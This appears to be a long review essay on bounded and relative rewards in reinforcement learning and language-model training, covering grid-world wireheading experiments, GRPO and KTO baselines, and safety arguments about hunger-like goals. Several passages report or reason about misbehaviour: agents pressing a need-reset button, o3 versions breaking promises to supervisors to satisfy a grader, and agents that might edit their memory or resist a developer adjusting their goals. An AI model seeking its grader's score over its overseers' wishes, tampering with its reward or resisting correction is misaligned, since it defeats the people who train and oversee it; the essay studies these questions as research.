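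*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proves that an agent rewarded for improving can earn only a limited total reward if its improvement is measured on a fixed test. The agent gains reward for each fall in its test error and loses reward for each rise. If its error starts at 5 and can't go below 2, it can earn at most 3, however long it studies and in whatever order. The agent is satiable in each subject because each contains a limited amount to learn.

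They also had programs choose which of 32 kinds of grid puzzle to train on. Eight kinds were pure noise. A program rewarded for making errors spent 50% of its training on noise, while one rewarded for progress on the test spent 22%, and one choosing at random would have spent 25%. The program rewarded for progress reached 38.7% accuracy, higher than any other except one that knew in advance which puzzles were learnable. But random choice reached 37.6%, so rewarding progress helped only a little.

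The limit disappears if the agent isn't penalized for getting worse, because it can then earn reward repeatedly by forgetting and relearning the same thing, much as the cycling program drove in circles. In all 20 runs of Mittal and Gupta's experiment, an agent rewarded only for gains received more total reward than its actual improvement. The limit also depends on keeping the test fixed. When Mittal and Gupta measured progress on the material an agent had chosen for itself, it was about 40 times as large as on the fixed test.

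Schmidhuber's agent builds its model from its own growing history of observations, so the proof doesn't limit how much reward it can earn. He wanted an agent that never stops producing new and surprising data. As with Gershman's agent, each subject eventually stops yielding reward, but the agent can continue to earn it as long as it keeps finding or inventing subjects.

Gershman's agent would still choose differently from one rewarded for learning progress. It gains nothing from discovering that a goal is less rewarding than it had thought, whereas an agent rewarded for improving its model might learn a lot from this. Gershman sees avoiding unpleasant surprises as an advantage, but it also gives an agent that is too optimistic about a goal a reason not to check. He compares this to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid being tested.

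### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the same prediction error to define an agent's happiness at each moment. Their definition is Schultz's formula for the dopamine response, which includes changes in predicted future reward. They considered using the reward itself, as Dubey and colleagues later did, but rejected it because adding 100 to every reward would then make the agent much happier, even though it would face exactly the same problem and have no reason to act differently.

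Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness counts news about the future as well as the reward just received. In their example, a passenger on a plane gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her estimate of her future falls far more, so she is unhappy. Good luck can make an agent happy, but bad luck cancels this out over time, so an agent can be happy on average only if it underestimates what is coming. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, and they connect this with the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to return to their normal level of happiness.

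Q-learning agents may do even worse. They estimate the value of always choosing the best action, but they sometimes choose at random, so on average they get less than they estimate. By Daswani and Leike's definition, such an agent can't be happy on average once it has learned those values correctly, even if it has no aspiration level.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition of happiness on data from 17,658 players of Rutledge and colleagues' smartphone game. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the happiness players reported, compared with 0.59 for a model based on the rewards alone and 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' own model. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so a reward was nearly the same as its difference from the expected reward.

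An agent can have an expected happiness of zero without looking for more. An agent that pursues food and predicts it correctly will stay where it is if no other place offers more, like the monkey that keeps pressing the better lever, while Gershman's agent will leave. Both have an expected happiness of zero on Daswani and Leike's definition, but only Gershman's agent tries to raise it.

Daswani and Leike point out that an agent trying to raise its happiness could fix its estimates below the worst possible outcome. It would then be pleasantly surprised at every step and have no reason to do anything sensible. Gershman argues that his agent would be hard to fool in this way. If it made everything rewarding, its estimates would rise to match and the prediction errors would vanish. It could inflate the errors by learning more slowly, but it would then get less value.

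His second reply works only if the agent can't control its own estimates, or if it puts enough weight on value itself. Suppose the pure version of his agent has learned the new maze in the table and can reset its estimate from 80% to 10%. The maze would again be worth 0.70 to it, and it could repeat the reset as often as it liked. The agent would then be insatiable for a single maze and would have no need to look for another goal.

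## Bounded, need-based reward tested in artificial agents

Capping a reward limits how much an agent can gain by cheating, so a capped reward ought to be safer than one that the agent can renew by resetting its own estimates. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a reward modelled on hunger. As intended, cheating never produced more reward than doing the task, but nearly all the agents that were able to cheat still failed at the task.

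### Three needs and a maximum of 0.75

The agents learned DoorKey, a standard test in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, reduced slightly for each step taken. Metoyer added a second reward to guide them, a technique called reward shaping.

For this second reward, each agent had three needs: to see something new, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each need lay between 0 and 1, started every attempt at 0.5 and grew slightly with every step. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or opening a door removed the matching need entirely. The agent's drive was

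drive = (need to explore)² + (need to grasp)² + (need to open)²

and its reward at each step was the drive before the step minus the drive after it, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. With all three needs at 0.5, the drive is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. An agent that picked up the key straight away would reduce it to 0.50 and earn 0.25.

Metoyer proved that no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from relieving needs in one attempt. Without discounting, the rewards telescope to the starting drive minus the final drive, and the final drive can't be below zero. With a discount factor γ and an attempt of T steps, the total is

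0.75 − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) D_T

where D₁ is the drive after the first step, D₂ the drive after the second, and so on. Everything after the 0.75 is subtracted and none of it can be negative, so the limit still holds.

The limit prevents an agent from gaining net reward by repeating an action. Suppose the needs grow by 1/40 per step, and an agent drops the key and picks it up again ten steps later. By then its need to grasp has grown to 0.25, so picking up the key earns a reward of 0.0625. But the agent has already lost 0.0625 while the need was growing.

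### A button that resets the needs

Metoyer then gave the agents a way to cheat. One of their seven actions, which does nothing in the ordinary game, became a button that set all three needs to zero. An agent that pressed it at the start of an attempt earned the full 0.75 at once. This is a form of wireheading, obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its inputs instead of doing the task. The proof still applies, because the button is just another way to bring the drive down to zero.

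The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. A run counted as solved if at least 90% of the agent's attempts towards the end succeeded. The table shows results for two rates at which the needs grew, with and without normalization, a common setting that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without the button | Solved with the button | Share of steps spent pressing |
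|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 19% |

Altogether, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which required unlocking a door and picking up a ball, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and in 0 of 20 with it.

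In DoorKey, agents with normalization but no needs, rewarded only for reaching the goal, solved 11 of 20 runs. Slowly growing needs therefore helped when agents couldn't reset them and hurt when they could. The benefit probably came from rewarding agents for the key and the door. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast as the others, so there was no sign that regrowing needs sped up learning.

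These agents pressed their button less often than the word "wireheading" suggests. In two of the four settings, they pressed it on fewer than 14% of steps, the rate expected from choosing at random, and overall their behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. Metoyer therefore thinks it is safer to say that the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper with their needs.

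### Why this is a failure of learning

The agents had no reason to give up the task, because they could cheat by pressing the button and still reach the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75 per attempt. An agent that presses the button on its first step and reaches the goal 17 steps later earns 0.75 from the button and about 0.97 from the goal. At the slower growth rate, it loses at most 0.03 as its needs grow back, which leaves about 1.7.

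Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts and found that in every one, at least one route to the goal earned more than an agent could earn without reaching it. When the button was available, the best routes tried included one or two presses and earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

Metoyer's untested explanation is that the agents' needs were easy to satisfy, and that the reward for reaching the goal may have been too rare to stand out among the frequent small rewards for pressing the button. Even an agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, so its needs never grow very large. The trained agents were close to random and still collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward from their needs, so they had almost nothing left to gain there. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 1.5% of training,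 but most never learned to do it again.

The button also removed the guidance that the needs had provided. Without the button, an agent that picks up the key early gets a reward of about 0.25. If the agent pressed the button ten steps earlier, its need to grasp is only about 0.06 at the slower growth rate, and picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.004. The lost guidance can't be the whole explanation, since agents that never had it still solved 11 of 20 runs.

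Charging for the button solved the problem. In the next table, the needs grow by 1/160 per step and normalization is on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents still pressed about 27 times per attempt and so lost about 0.27. At 0.1, pressing as often would have lost them 2.7, more than an agent could earn. Metoyer had expected most agents to keep pressing at that penalty and fail, but all 20 learned the task, although more slowly than agents without a button. There were no runs with penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which the behavior changes is unknown. A designer can also penalize only the shortcuts she knows about.

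### An unlimited bonus in the same grid

For comparison, Metoyer replaced the needs with a constant bonus that gave the agent the same reward for every pickup, however recent the last one was. In all 20 runs, the agents kept picking up objects instead of finishing the task. They did so about 297 times per attempt, out of a possible 320 in 640 steps, since picking up and dropping an object takes at least two steps.

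These agents had learned an effective way to maximize their reward, since they collected a bonus of about 77 per attempt and reaching the goal gives at most 1. The constant bonus has the same fault as the reward for the simulated bicycle that went round in circles, because nothing is deducted between one bonus and the next. When needs grow over time, relieving them only recovers reward the agent has already lost.

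Metoyer ran the constant bonus without normalization, and in that condition no agent with growing needs farmed them. With normalization, some did, even though they couldn't gain from it, and farming became more common as the needs grew faster. None of 20 agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 did at 1/40, and 18 did at 1/30. At a still higher growth rate, the agents that farmed kept their need to grasp low by repeatedly picking up the key, while their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. They lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per attempt. In the second task, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but none was farming by the end.

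These results come from a single-author preprint that tested one learning algorithm on two small grids. Metoyer kept nearly all of the algorithm's settings fixed, including one that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a good deal because the agents that failed stayed close to random. The check on the 200 layouts came after the experiments. However, Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round and reported how they all turned out. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 were unsupported, including a formula for when agents would farm and the prediction that farming would carry over to the second task. The main prediction, that the button would keep agents from learning the task, held in both tasks by margins far too wide to be due to chance.

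### Language models asked to hold a target

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argued that bounded objectives are safer because they lower the stakes of optimisation and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. The working paper sets out eight main test environments, again on grids, for agents that should stop when they have enough. In one, an agent loses points for eating too little or too much. Another adds water, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of it. A third adds gold, which has no upper limit, so an agent may neglect food and water to collect more. Pihlakas thinks that goals without a natural limit, such as gold, should at least have diminishing returns.

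*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on similar tasks. These tasks had no grid, so the models only read numbers and answered with numbers. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run.

In the simplest task with a target, the model had to keep one quantity close to a set level. At each step it chose how much to consume, which raised the quantity, and the quantity also changed by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model earned 1 point for every unit it consumed. If the quantity was more than 10 units away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the distance. Both models mostly kept the quantity close to the target.

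With two independent quantities to regulate, both models often drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 232 too high. In another, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. In step 99 it consumed 325 units, which left the second quantity 10,984 above its target. It received 325 points for consuming them and a penalty of about 110,000. At every step that Pihlakas and Kuriakose list from this run, the first quantity was within 10 units of its target.

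A further task had no targets. The model divided ten units per step between two totals. Each unit added to a total was worth less than the one before, and the model was penalized for letting the totals drift apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, gradually shifted towards the first total and gave it everything from step 11. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Before penalties, these were worth about 254 points, compared with about 337 for an even split. The penalty in the last step alone was 460. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results, but even with this hint, GPT-4o mini went from an even split to giving one total everything within six steps.

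Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their logs but no failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide what happened, because the runs went wrong at different steps and on different quantities. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but they could still have counted the failures. For GPT-4o mini with two targets, the annotated file contains only runs with failures and has at least nine sheets, so at least nine of the ten runs probably went wrong in some way. Some of these may not have been runaway cases, since the researchers also count milder faults, such as using only two different answers when more were available. They add that once a model had gone wrong, it usually did not recover.

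### Wanting more or repeating a pattern

The researchers compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pursues one goal without limit. The comparison fits the numbers, but GPT-4o mini accepted a penalty of 110,000 for a gain of 325, so it was not maximising the reward it had been shown.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations but do not test them. One is that training often combines different goals in a simple weighted sum, which would teach a model that enough of one thing can make up for any shortage of another. Another is that the model copies its own earlier answers, which were included in its input at every step. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, and a sequence like 15, 20, 25, 30 looks more like a continued pattern than a growing appetite.

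GPT-4o mini's behaviour in a fourth task also favours the second explanation. The model harvested potatoes from a field that held at most 20, and the potatoes regrew faster the more were left. In one run, it began taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation when the field held about 12, and continued until the end, when the field was full. By the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 every time from the full field without the field shrinking over time. GPT-4o mini therefore consumed far too much in one task and too little in this one, repeating a simple sequence in both. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, tended to take too many potatoes, which slowed their regrowth.

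If the model was copying its earlier answers, it was not insatiable in any interesting sense, because it would also have kept eating too little once it had started to. Researchers could test this by hiding those answers, which the models didn't need for these tasks. They could also change the instructions, which told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" and may have steered them towards the points for consumption. Both models were small even for 2024, and the results are a poor guide to what current models would do.

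The two sets of experiments also differ in how they used the bounded reward. Metoyer's agents learned their behaviour from it, while the language models had already finished training and only read about it in their instructions. The language models' failures show that giving a model a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, but they are weak evidence about models trained on bounded rewards.

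### What a bound on reward protects against

A bound protects against one specific danger, that an agent can earn the most reward by abandoning the task and exploiting a loophole forever. An agent that planned perfectly would pick up the key about 300 times under the constant bonus, but under the bounded reward it would press the button at most once or twice on its way to the goal. The protection therefore improves as agents get better at finding the best policy, as long as the task gives enough reward on top of what they can get by cheating.

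Bounding the reward doesn't protect against agents that learn badly. Agents with growing needs farmed those needs at a loss, and agents with a button stayed close to a random policy when a far better one was available. A bound may even make this worse if the maximum is easy to reach, because an agent close to it has little left to learn from. Something similar can happen to an animal that fills up on saccharin, but the animal will eventually starve, whereas the agent's needs really were at zero.

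A bound on reward also does not limit what an agent does to the world. GPT-4o mini could not gain reward by exceeding its target, yet it exceeded it by more than 10,000 units. If those units had been doses of a drug or orders to a supplier, they would still have been given or sent, even though the reward was designed to punish excess. A hard limit on the action, such as refusing any order above 20 units, would have kept the excess far smaller, whether the model was maximising something or only counting upwards in fives.

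## Baselines in the training of language models

When developers train a language model with rewards, the training algorithm often subtracts a baseline from the rewards before using them to update the model. This subtraction mainly affects how efficiently the model learns and barely changes which behaviour the training favours, so it gives little reason to think that the model itself values outcomes relative to a baseline.

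### Scoring answers against each other

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and a program or a second model scores each answer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

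PPO, the algorithm that Metoyer's agents used, normally needs a separate network to predict rewards, and for language models that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces the network's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Training with 64 sampled answers per question raised DeepSeekMath's score on a test of competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%.

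According to *OR Else* (2026), DeepSeek later applied the approach on a larger scale to train its reasoning model R1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on problems with checkable answers. Their description applies to published methods, and companies that keep their training private may use others.

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. The table shows what happens as the model improves.

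| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A right answer counts for less as right answers become more common, much as a predicted drop of juice stops producing a dopamine burst. When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and learning from that question stops. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a collection of 215,608 maths problems, 44% of groups of eight answers would be entirely right or entirely wrong. The training described in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) discards groups whose advantages are all zero and samples new ones. Its reward also depends on features such as length, so the model can still learn from a group of successes.

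A model that has stopped learning from a question keeps giving the right answer, because nothing pushes it towards a different one, whereas Gershman's agent would lose interest in the question. If the model later fails once in eight attempts, the wrong answer has an advantage of −0.875, and training makes that answer less likely.

Learning stops when all four answers are right because the reward can't exceed 1. Suppose the model instead writes programs and its reward is their speed, with no upper limit. Four programs that score 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 have the same advantages as four that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so training would favor the fastest program equally strongly in either group. Whether the model can reach a point where it has nothing left to gain therefore depends on the reward, not the baseline.

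### Why the baseline leaves the goal unchanged

The proof takes only a few lines, and Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give a version of it. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, R(y) the reward for that answer, and b a baseline that doesn't depend on y. The expected update to the model is the sum, over all possible answers, of

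p(y) × (R(y) − b) × ∇log p(y)

where ∇ means the rate of change as the model's parameters change. Since p(y) × ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y), the baseline's total contribution is

−b × (sum of all ∇p(y)) = −b × ∇(sum of all p(y)) = −b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel.

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter gives the right answer 25% of the time. With the usual logistic formula for the probability, the update is 0.75 times the advantage after a right answer and −0.25 times the advantage after a wrong one. A positive update makes the right answer more likely.

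| Baseline | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | −6.75 | 2.5 | 0.1875 |

With a baseline of 10, even a right answer scores far below the baseline, so giving one makes the model less likely to give it again. But wrong answers are three times as common, and their combined effect, which makes a right answer more likely, is slightly larger. The average update is the same as with no baseline, but individual updates vary so widely that the model would need many more attempts to learn reliably. Developers subtract a baseline near the usual reward because it reduces this variation.

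The learning signal is therefore relative, but the objective is stationary, since the same outcome earns the same reward whatever came before. A right answer earns 1 whether the model has been failing or succeeding, and the model is trained to maximise its average reward. Training also doesn't favour holding back to keep the baseline low, which Rayo and Becker's gatherer might do if she looked ahead.

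### Three corrections

The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer, but a group's average includes the answer's own reward. Han and Hu show that this multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers, which shrinks it without changing its direction. In the group of four, comparing each answer with the other three would give advantages of 1 and −1/3. Multiplying these by 3/4 gives the original 0.75 and −0.25. A developer can make up for the smaller update by raising the learning rate. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) derive the same factor.

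Dividing by the spread of the scores has a larger effect. The original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that this weights questions differently depending on their difficulty, and proposed removing the division. Bay and Yearick explain that, for large groups, the division changes the objective from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. Raising the success rate from 5% to 6% then counts a little over twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The new objective is still stationary, and it is still highest when the model always succeeds.

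By Bay and Yearick's formula, other things being equal, a group of eight answers with seven right moves the model 66% as much as an evenly split group. Without the division, it would move the model 44% as much. The division therefore gives lopsided groups more influence, but still less than evenly split ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates this effect when it says the division makes the formula respond most strongly to questions that are almost decided.

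Han and Hu also describe a case in which the baseline stops being neutral. Developers often generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and small differences between the programs change the probabilities of the answers. The algorithm weights each answer to correct for this, but it usually limits extreme weights to keep training stable. The changes in probability then no longer cancel exactly, so adding a constant to every reward can alter the expected update. This flaw in the estimate, which Han and Hu show how to repair, doesn't give the model a goal of beating its own average.

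### Subtracting a running average

Some programs learn from a task that never ends, such as managing a queue, so they have no separate attempts to compare. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) recommend subtracting a running average from every reward. This average follows the same rule as the moving baseline in the worked example, but the goal is to maximise the average reward itself over the long run.

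They illustrate the benefit with a program that cycles through three states, A, B and C, and gets a reward of 3 each time it moves from A to B. Its average reward is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three states have these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Rewards minus the average | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

The differences between the states are the same in both rows. Subtracting the average removes 100 from every value, so the program can learn the small differences without first learning a large number that doesn't affect its choices. If its estimate of the average is wrong, every value shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Naik and colleagues found that centering sped up learning, especially with discount factors close to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025)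 reports gains with neural networks that control simulated robots.

Once such a program has learned its task, its rewards minus the average come to about zero, however well it does, so by the treadmill's logic it has gained nothing. But when it compares actions, it treats the average as fixed, as the naive agent does in the worked example. This is a mistake for the naive agent but not for the program, because the program's designers want a high level of reward and value a permanent improvement as much in the hundredth year as in the first.

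### A training method based on prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't use its baseline neutrally. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) designed it to train language models on answers that people have marked as good or bad, and took the idea of a reference point from prospect theory.

Let r measure how much more likely an answer has become than it was under a fixed earlier copy of the model, as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. The value of a good answer is

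1/(1 + e^(−β(r − z)))

and for a bad answer r and z change places. This valuation has both a ceiling and a moving baseline. With β at 0.1 and r at 20, raising r by one unit adds about 0.010 to the value of a good answer if z is 0, but about 0.025 if z has risen to 20.

The reference point thus determines which answers the model learns most from. Answers far above or below it have little effect, which helps if they are mislabeled but hurts if they are just difficult. If training crudely makes good answers more likely and also moves the model far from its earlier copy, z rises too and the value doesn't improve. The algorithm never adjusts the model to change z. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they use z "purely to control the loss saturation", meaning the point at which further change stops counting.

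Removing the reference point lowered one model's scores from 53.5 to 49.5 on school maths problems and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It made almost no difference on a test of general knowledge. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest setting the reference point, z, to zero in some cases where the model has already trained on the good answers, so the moving baseline is useful but not essential.

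The valuation in KTO models how a person would judge the text. Training on it doesn't require the language model to share that person's preferences, just as a salesperson can learn what customers like without liking it herself. By default, KTO gives good and bad answers equal weight, so it doesn't include loss aversion.

### What a trained model comes to value

The algorithm uses an advantage to adjust the model's parameters, but the model doesn't normally receive that number as input. It may learn to solve maths problems, to get high scores from whatever grades its answers, or to follow habits that happened to score well. The same gap between the training signal and what the learner comes to value weakens Schultz's argument about animals.

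Some models seem to keep track of how well they are doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used fewer than 1% of the units in a layer to predict whether a model would solve a problem. When they switched off the top 1% of these units in one of four layers, accuracy on maths problems fell from 75% to an average of 20%, while switching off random units made almost no difference. They call this evidence preliminary. They also found units that followed unexpected rises and falls in the chance of success, which they named "dopamine neurons". *The Value Axis* (2026) found a comparable signal using conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 in reply. These signals don't show that a model wants to do better than it expected, because it could track how well it is doing without wanting that.

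Language models show little sign of a human-like baseline in tests with money. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models how winning or losing small sums would feel. When a model rated one sum at a time, its ratings rose steeply and then flattened, and most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. When two of the models rated many sums together, the curvature almost disappeared. In choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts, a loss counted for 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as an equal gain, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) likewise found that some models were more sensitive to losses and others to gains.

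*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that these patterns may come from human writing. Marks and Vollberg found the flattening curve even in a model that had only learned to predict text, so training with advantages can't be its only cause. Because the sums were imaginary, the answers may be better evidence of how models describe feelings about money than of what they would pursue.

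The strongest evidence that training can change a model's aims concerns graders, the automated processes that score its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, all without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and others on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

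| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In coding style, too, copies increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Copies asked to choose between two other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a model trained to cheat was more than twice as sensitive to the grader as the original. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments in which training models to cheat made them behave worse on unfamiliar prompts.

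The trend was stronger in some tasks than in others, and safety training might have weakened it. But the results are good evidence that a model can come to care about its score when its developers wanted it to care about something else. They don't show that the model compares its score with a baseline. Although an answer has a positive advantage only if it scores above the group's average, a model that wants the grader's approval can aim for the highest score every time without knowing how the other answers scored.

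Researchers could test whether a trained model has a moving baseline by giving one copy a long run of high scores and another a long run of low ones. Both copies would then choose between a guaranteed middling score and a gamble on a higher one. If the copy accustomed to high scores gambled more often, even when both knew the odds, its past scores would have changed what it counts as enough.

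## Whether a fixed unbounded reward is more dangerous than a reward for change

In 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, proposed building AI agents with control loops like the ones that regulate human appetites. He expected such agents to be safer than one that maximises a fixed reward without limit, because they would stop when they had enough and people could adjust what the agents wanted.

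### Hunger as a model for AI

Millidge thought that many practical goals, like most of the body's needs, only require keeping something within a range. An agent with such a goal has little use for unlimited money or computing power, especially if the range is broad and easy to reach, so he expected much weaker instrumental convergence. But developers would have to find a way to build such goals into an AI and keep them stable.

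Millidge was even more interested in how hunger changes what an animal wants. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes food more attractive when the body is short of energy and less attractive after a meal. The much larger systems that learn and plan follow these changes, and people rarely resist them. In AI safety terms, these systems are corrigible, meaning they let something else correct their goals.

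The change can be immediate. In one experiment, animals that had always disliked very salty water went straight for it the first time they were short of salt. An ordinary reinforcement learning program would have to relearn its behaviour after its rewards changed like this. Millidge suggested that an agent could instead learn a separate value for each need and weight each value by how urgent that need is.

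Suppose one path is worth 10 for food and 4 for water, and another is worth 3 for food and 9 for water. A hungry agent that gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2 values the paths at 10.8 and 4.8. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the values become 6 and 9.6, so it switches paths without learning anything new. A developer could change the weights in the same way. These values are exact only while the agent's general way of behaving stays the same. Millidge called the evidence that this would work in large systems speculative.

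Millidge also gave a reason to doubt that the loops would last. He wrote that many people would probably remove theirs if they could, to get pleasure that never wore off. Humans may keep their loops mainly because they can't alter them, and an AI that can edit its own code might be able to. He said it was unclear whether an agent would stay corrigible once it could reflect on its goals and modify itself.

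A hunger loop can also be described as a fixed reward. The rule "food is worth a lot to a hungry agent and nothing to a full one" never changes, even though the agent's hunger does. An agent that plans ahead under this rule has a reason to control its own hunger. It may also have a reason to stop a developer from controlling it, if the developer's setting would leave the agent with less reward.

Millidge used the term "hedonic treadmill" for both hunger and the fading of happiness, but hunger has a fixed baseline, while the baseline for happiness moves. His argument about power assumes an agent can meet its goals permanently, or at least for the day, so it may not apply to an agent whose standards rise.

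### One choice for four agents

The agents in the worked example had either a linear or a bounded valuation, and either a fixed or a moving baseline. Suppose each starts with nothing and can choose either 10 units in every period or a 1% chance of 10,000 units in every period. As before, the discount factor is 0.99, a moving baseline closes a tenth of the gap each period, and the bounded agents value a gap of g at 1 − e^(−g/10).

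| Valuation | Baseline | Value of 10 for certain | Value of a 1% chance of 10,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed at 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Gamble |
| Linear | Moving | 92 | 917 | Gamble |
| Bounded | Fixed at 0 | 63 | 1.0 | Sure thing |
| Bounded | Moving | 7.1 | 0.5 | Sure thing |

Both linear agents gamble, and for both the gamble is worth ten times as much as the guaranteed 10 units. The moving baseline lowers the value of both options but doesn't change this ratio. Both bounded agents take the 10 units. Without discounting, the bounded agent with a moving baseline would still value the 10 units at about 7.9 and the gamble at about 0.7, so its choice doesn't depend on impatience.

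If the gamble represents an attempt to seize power that will probably fail, an unbounded reward for change is as dangerous as an unbounded reward for levels. A ceiling on value removes the appeal of such a gamble.

A moving baseline makes a bounded agent less cautious. With a fixed baseline, the agent would gamble only if its chance of winning were above 63%, but with a moving baseline, 14% would be enough. A gain of 10 loses half its size within seven periods as the baseline catches up, while a gain of 10,000 stays above 10 for about 65 periods. The larger prize therefore satisfies the agent for much longer, even though it is barely more satisfying at first.

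It still makes a foresighted linear agent less willing to work for its gains, as in the worked example. If the attempt had a one-off cost of 2,000, that agent would not make it, but a naive agent or one with a fixed baseline would.

### How valuing change can go wrong

The bounded agent with a moving baseline avoids gambles that have a small chance of a huge payoff, but it has to keep gaining more to stay satisfied. It could do so slowly and peacefully for a long time. In a finite world, it would eventually have to take resources from others or accept that its satisfaction would fade.

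An agent can also exceed its baseline by lowering it. In the linear example, starting the baseline one unit lower adds 9.2 to the agent's total reward, as much as a permanent extra unit does. If the linear agent could edit its memory of past outcomes, it could raise its reward without limit and without doing any work. A bounded agent would gain almost nothing more by lowering its baseline more than 50 units, but it would have to repeat the edit as the baseline rose again. Such edits would be a form of wireheading, and both agents would have a reason to protect their access to the memory.

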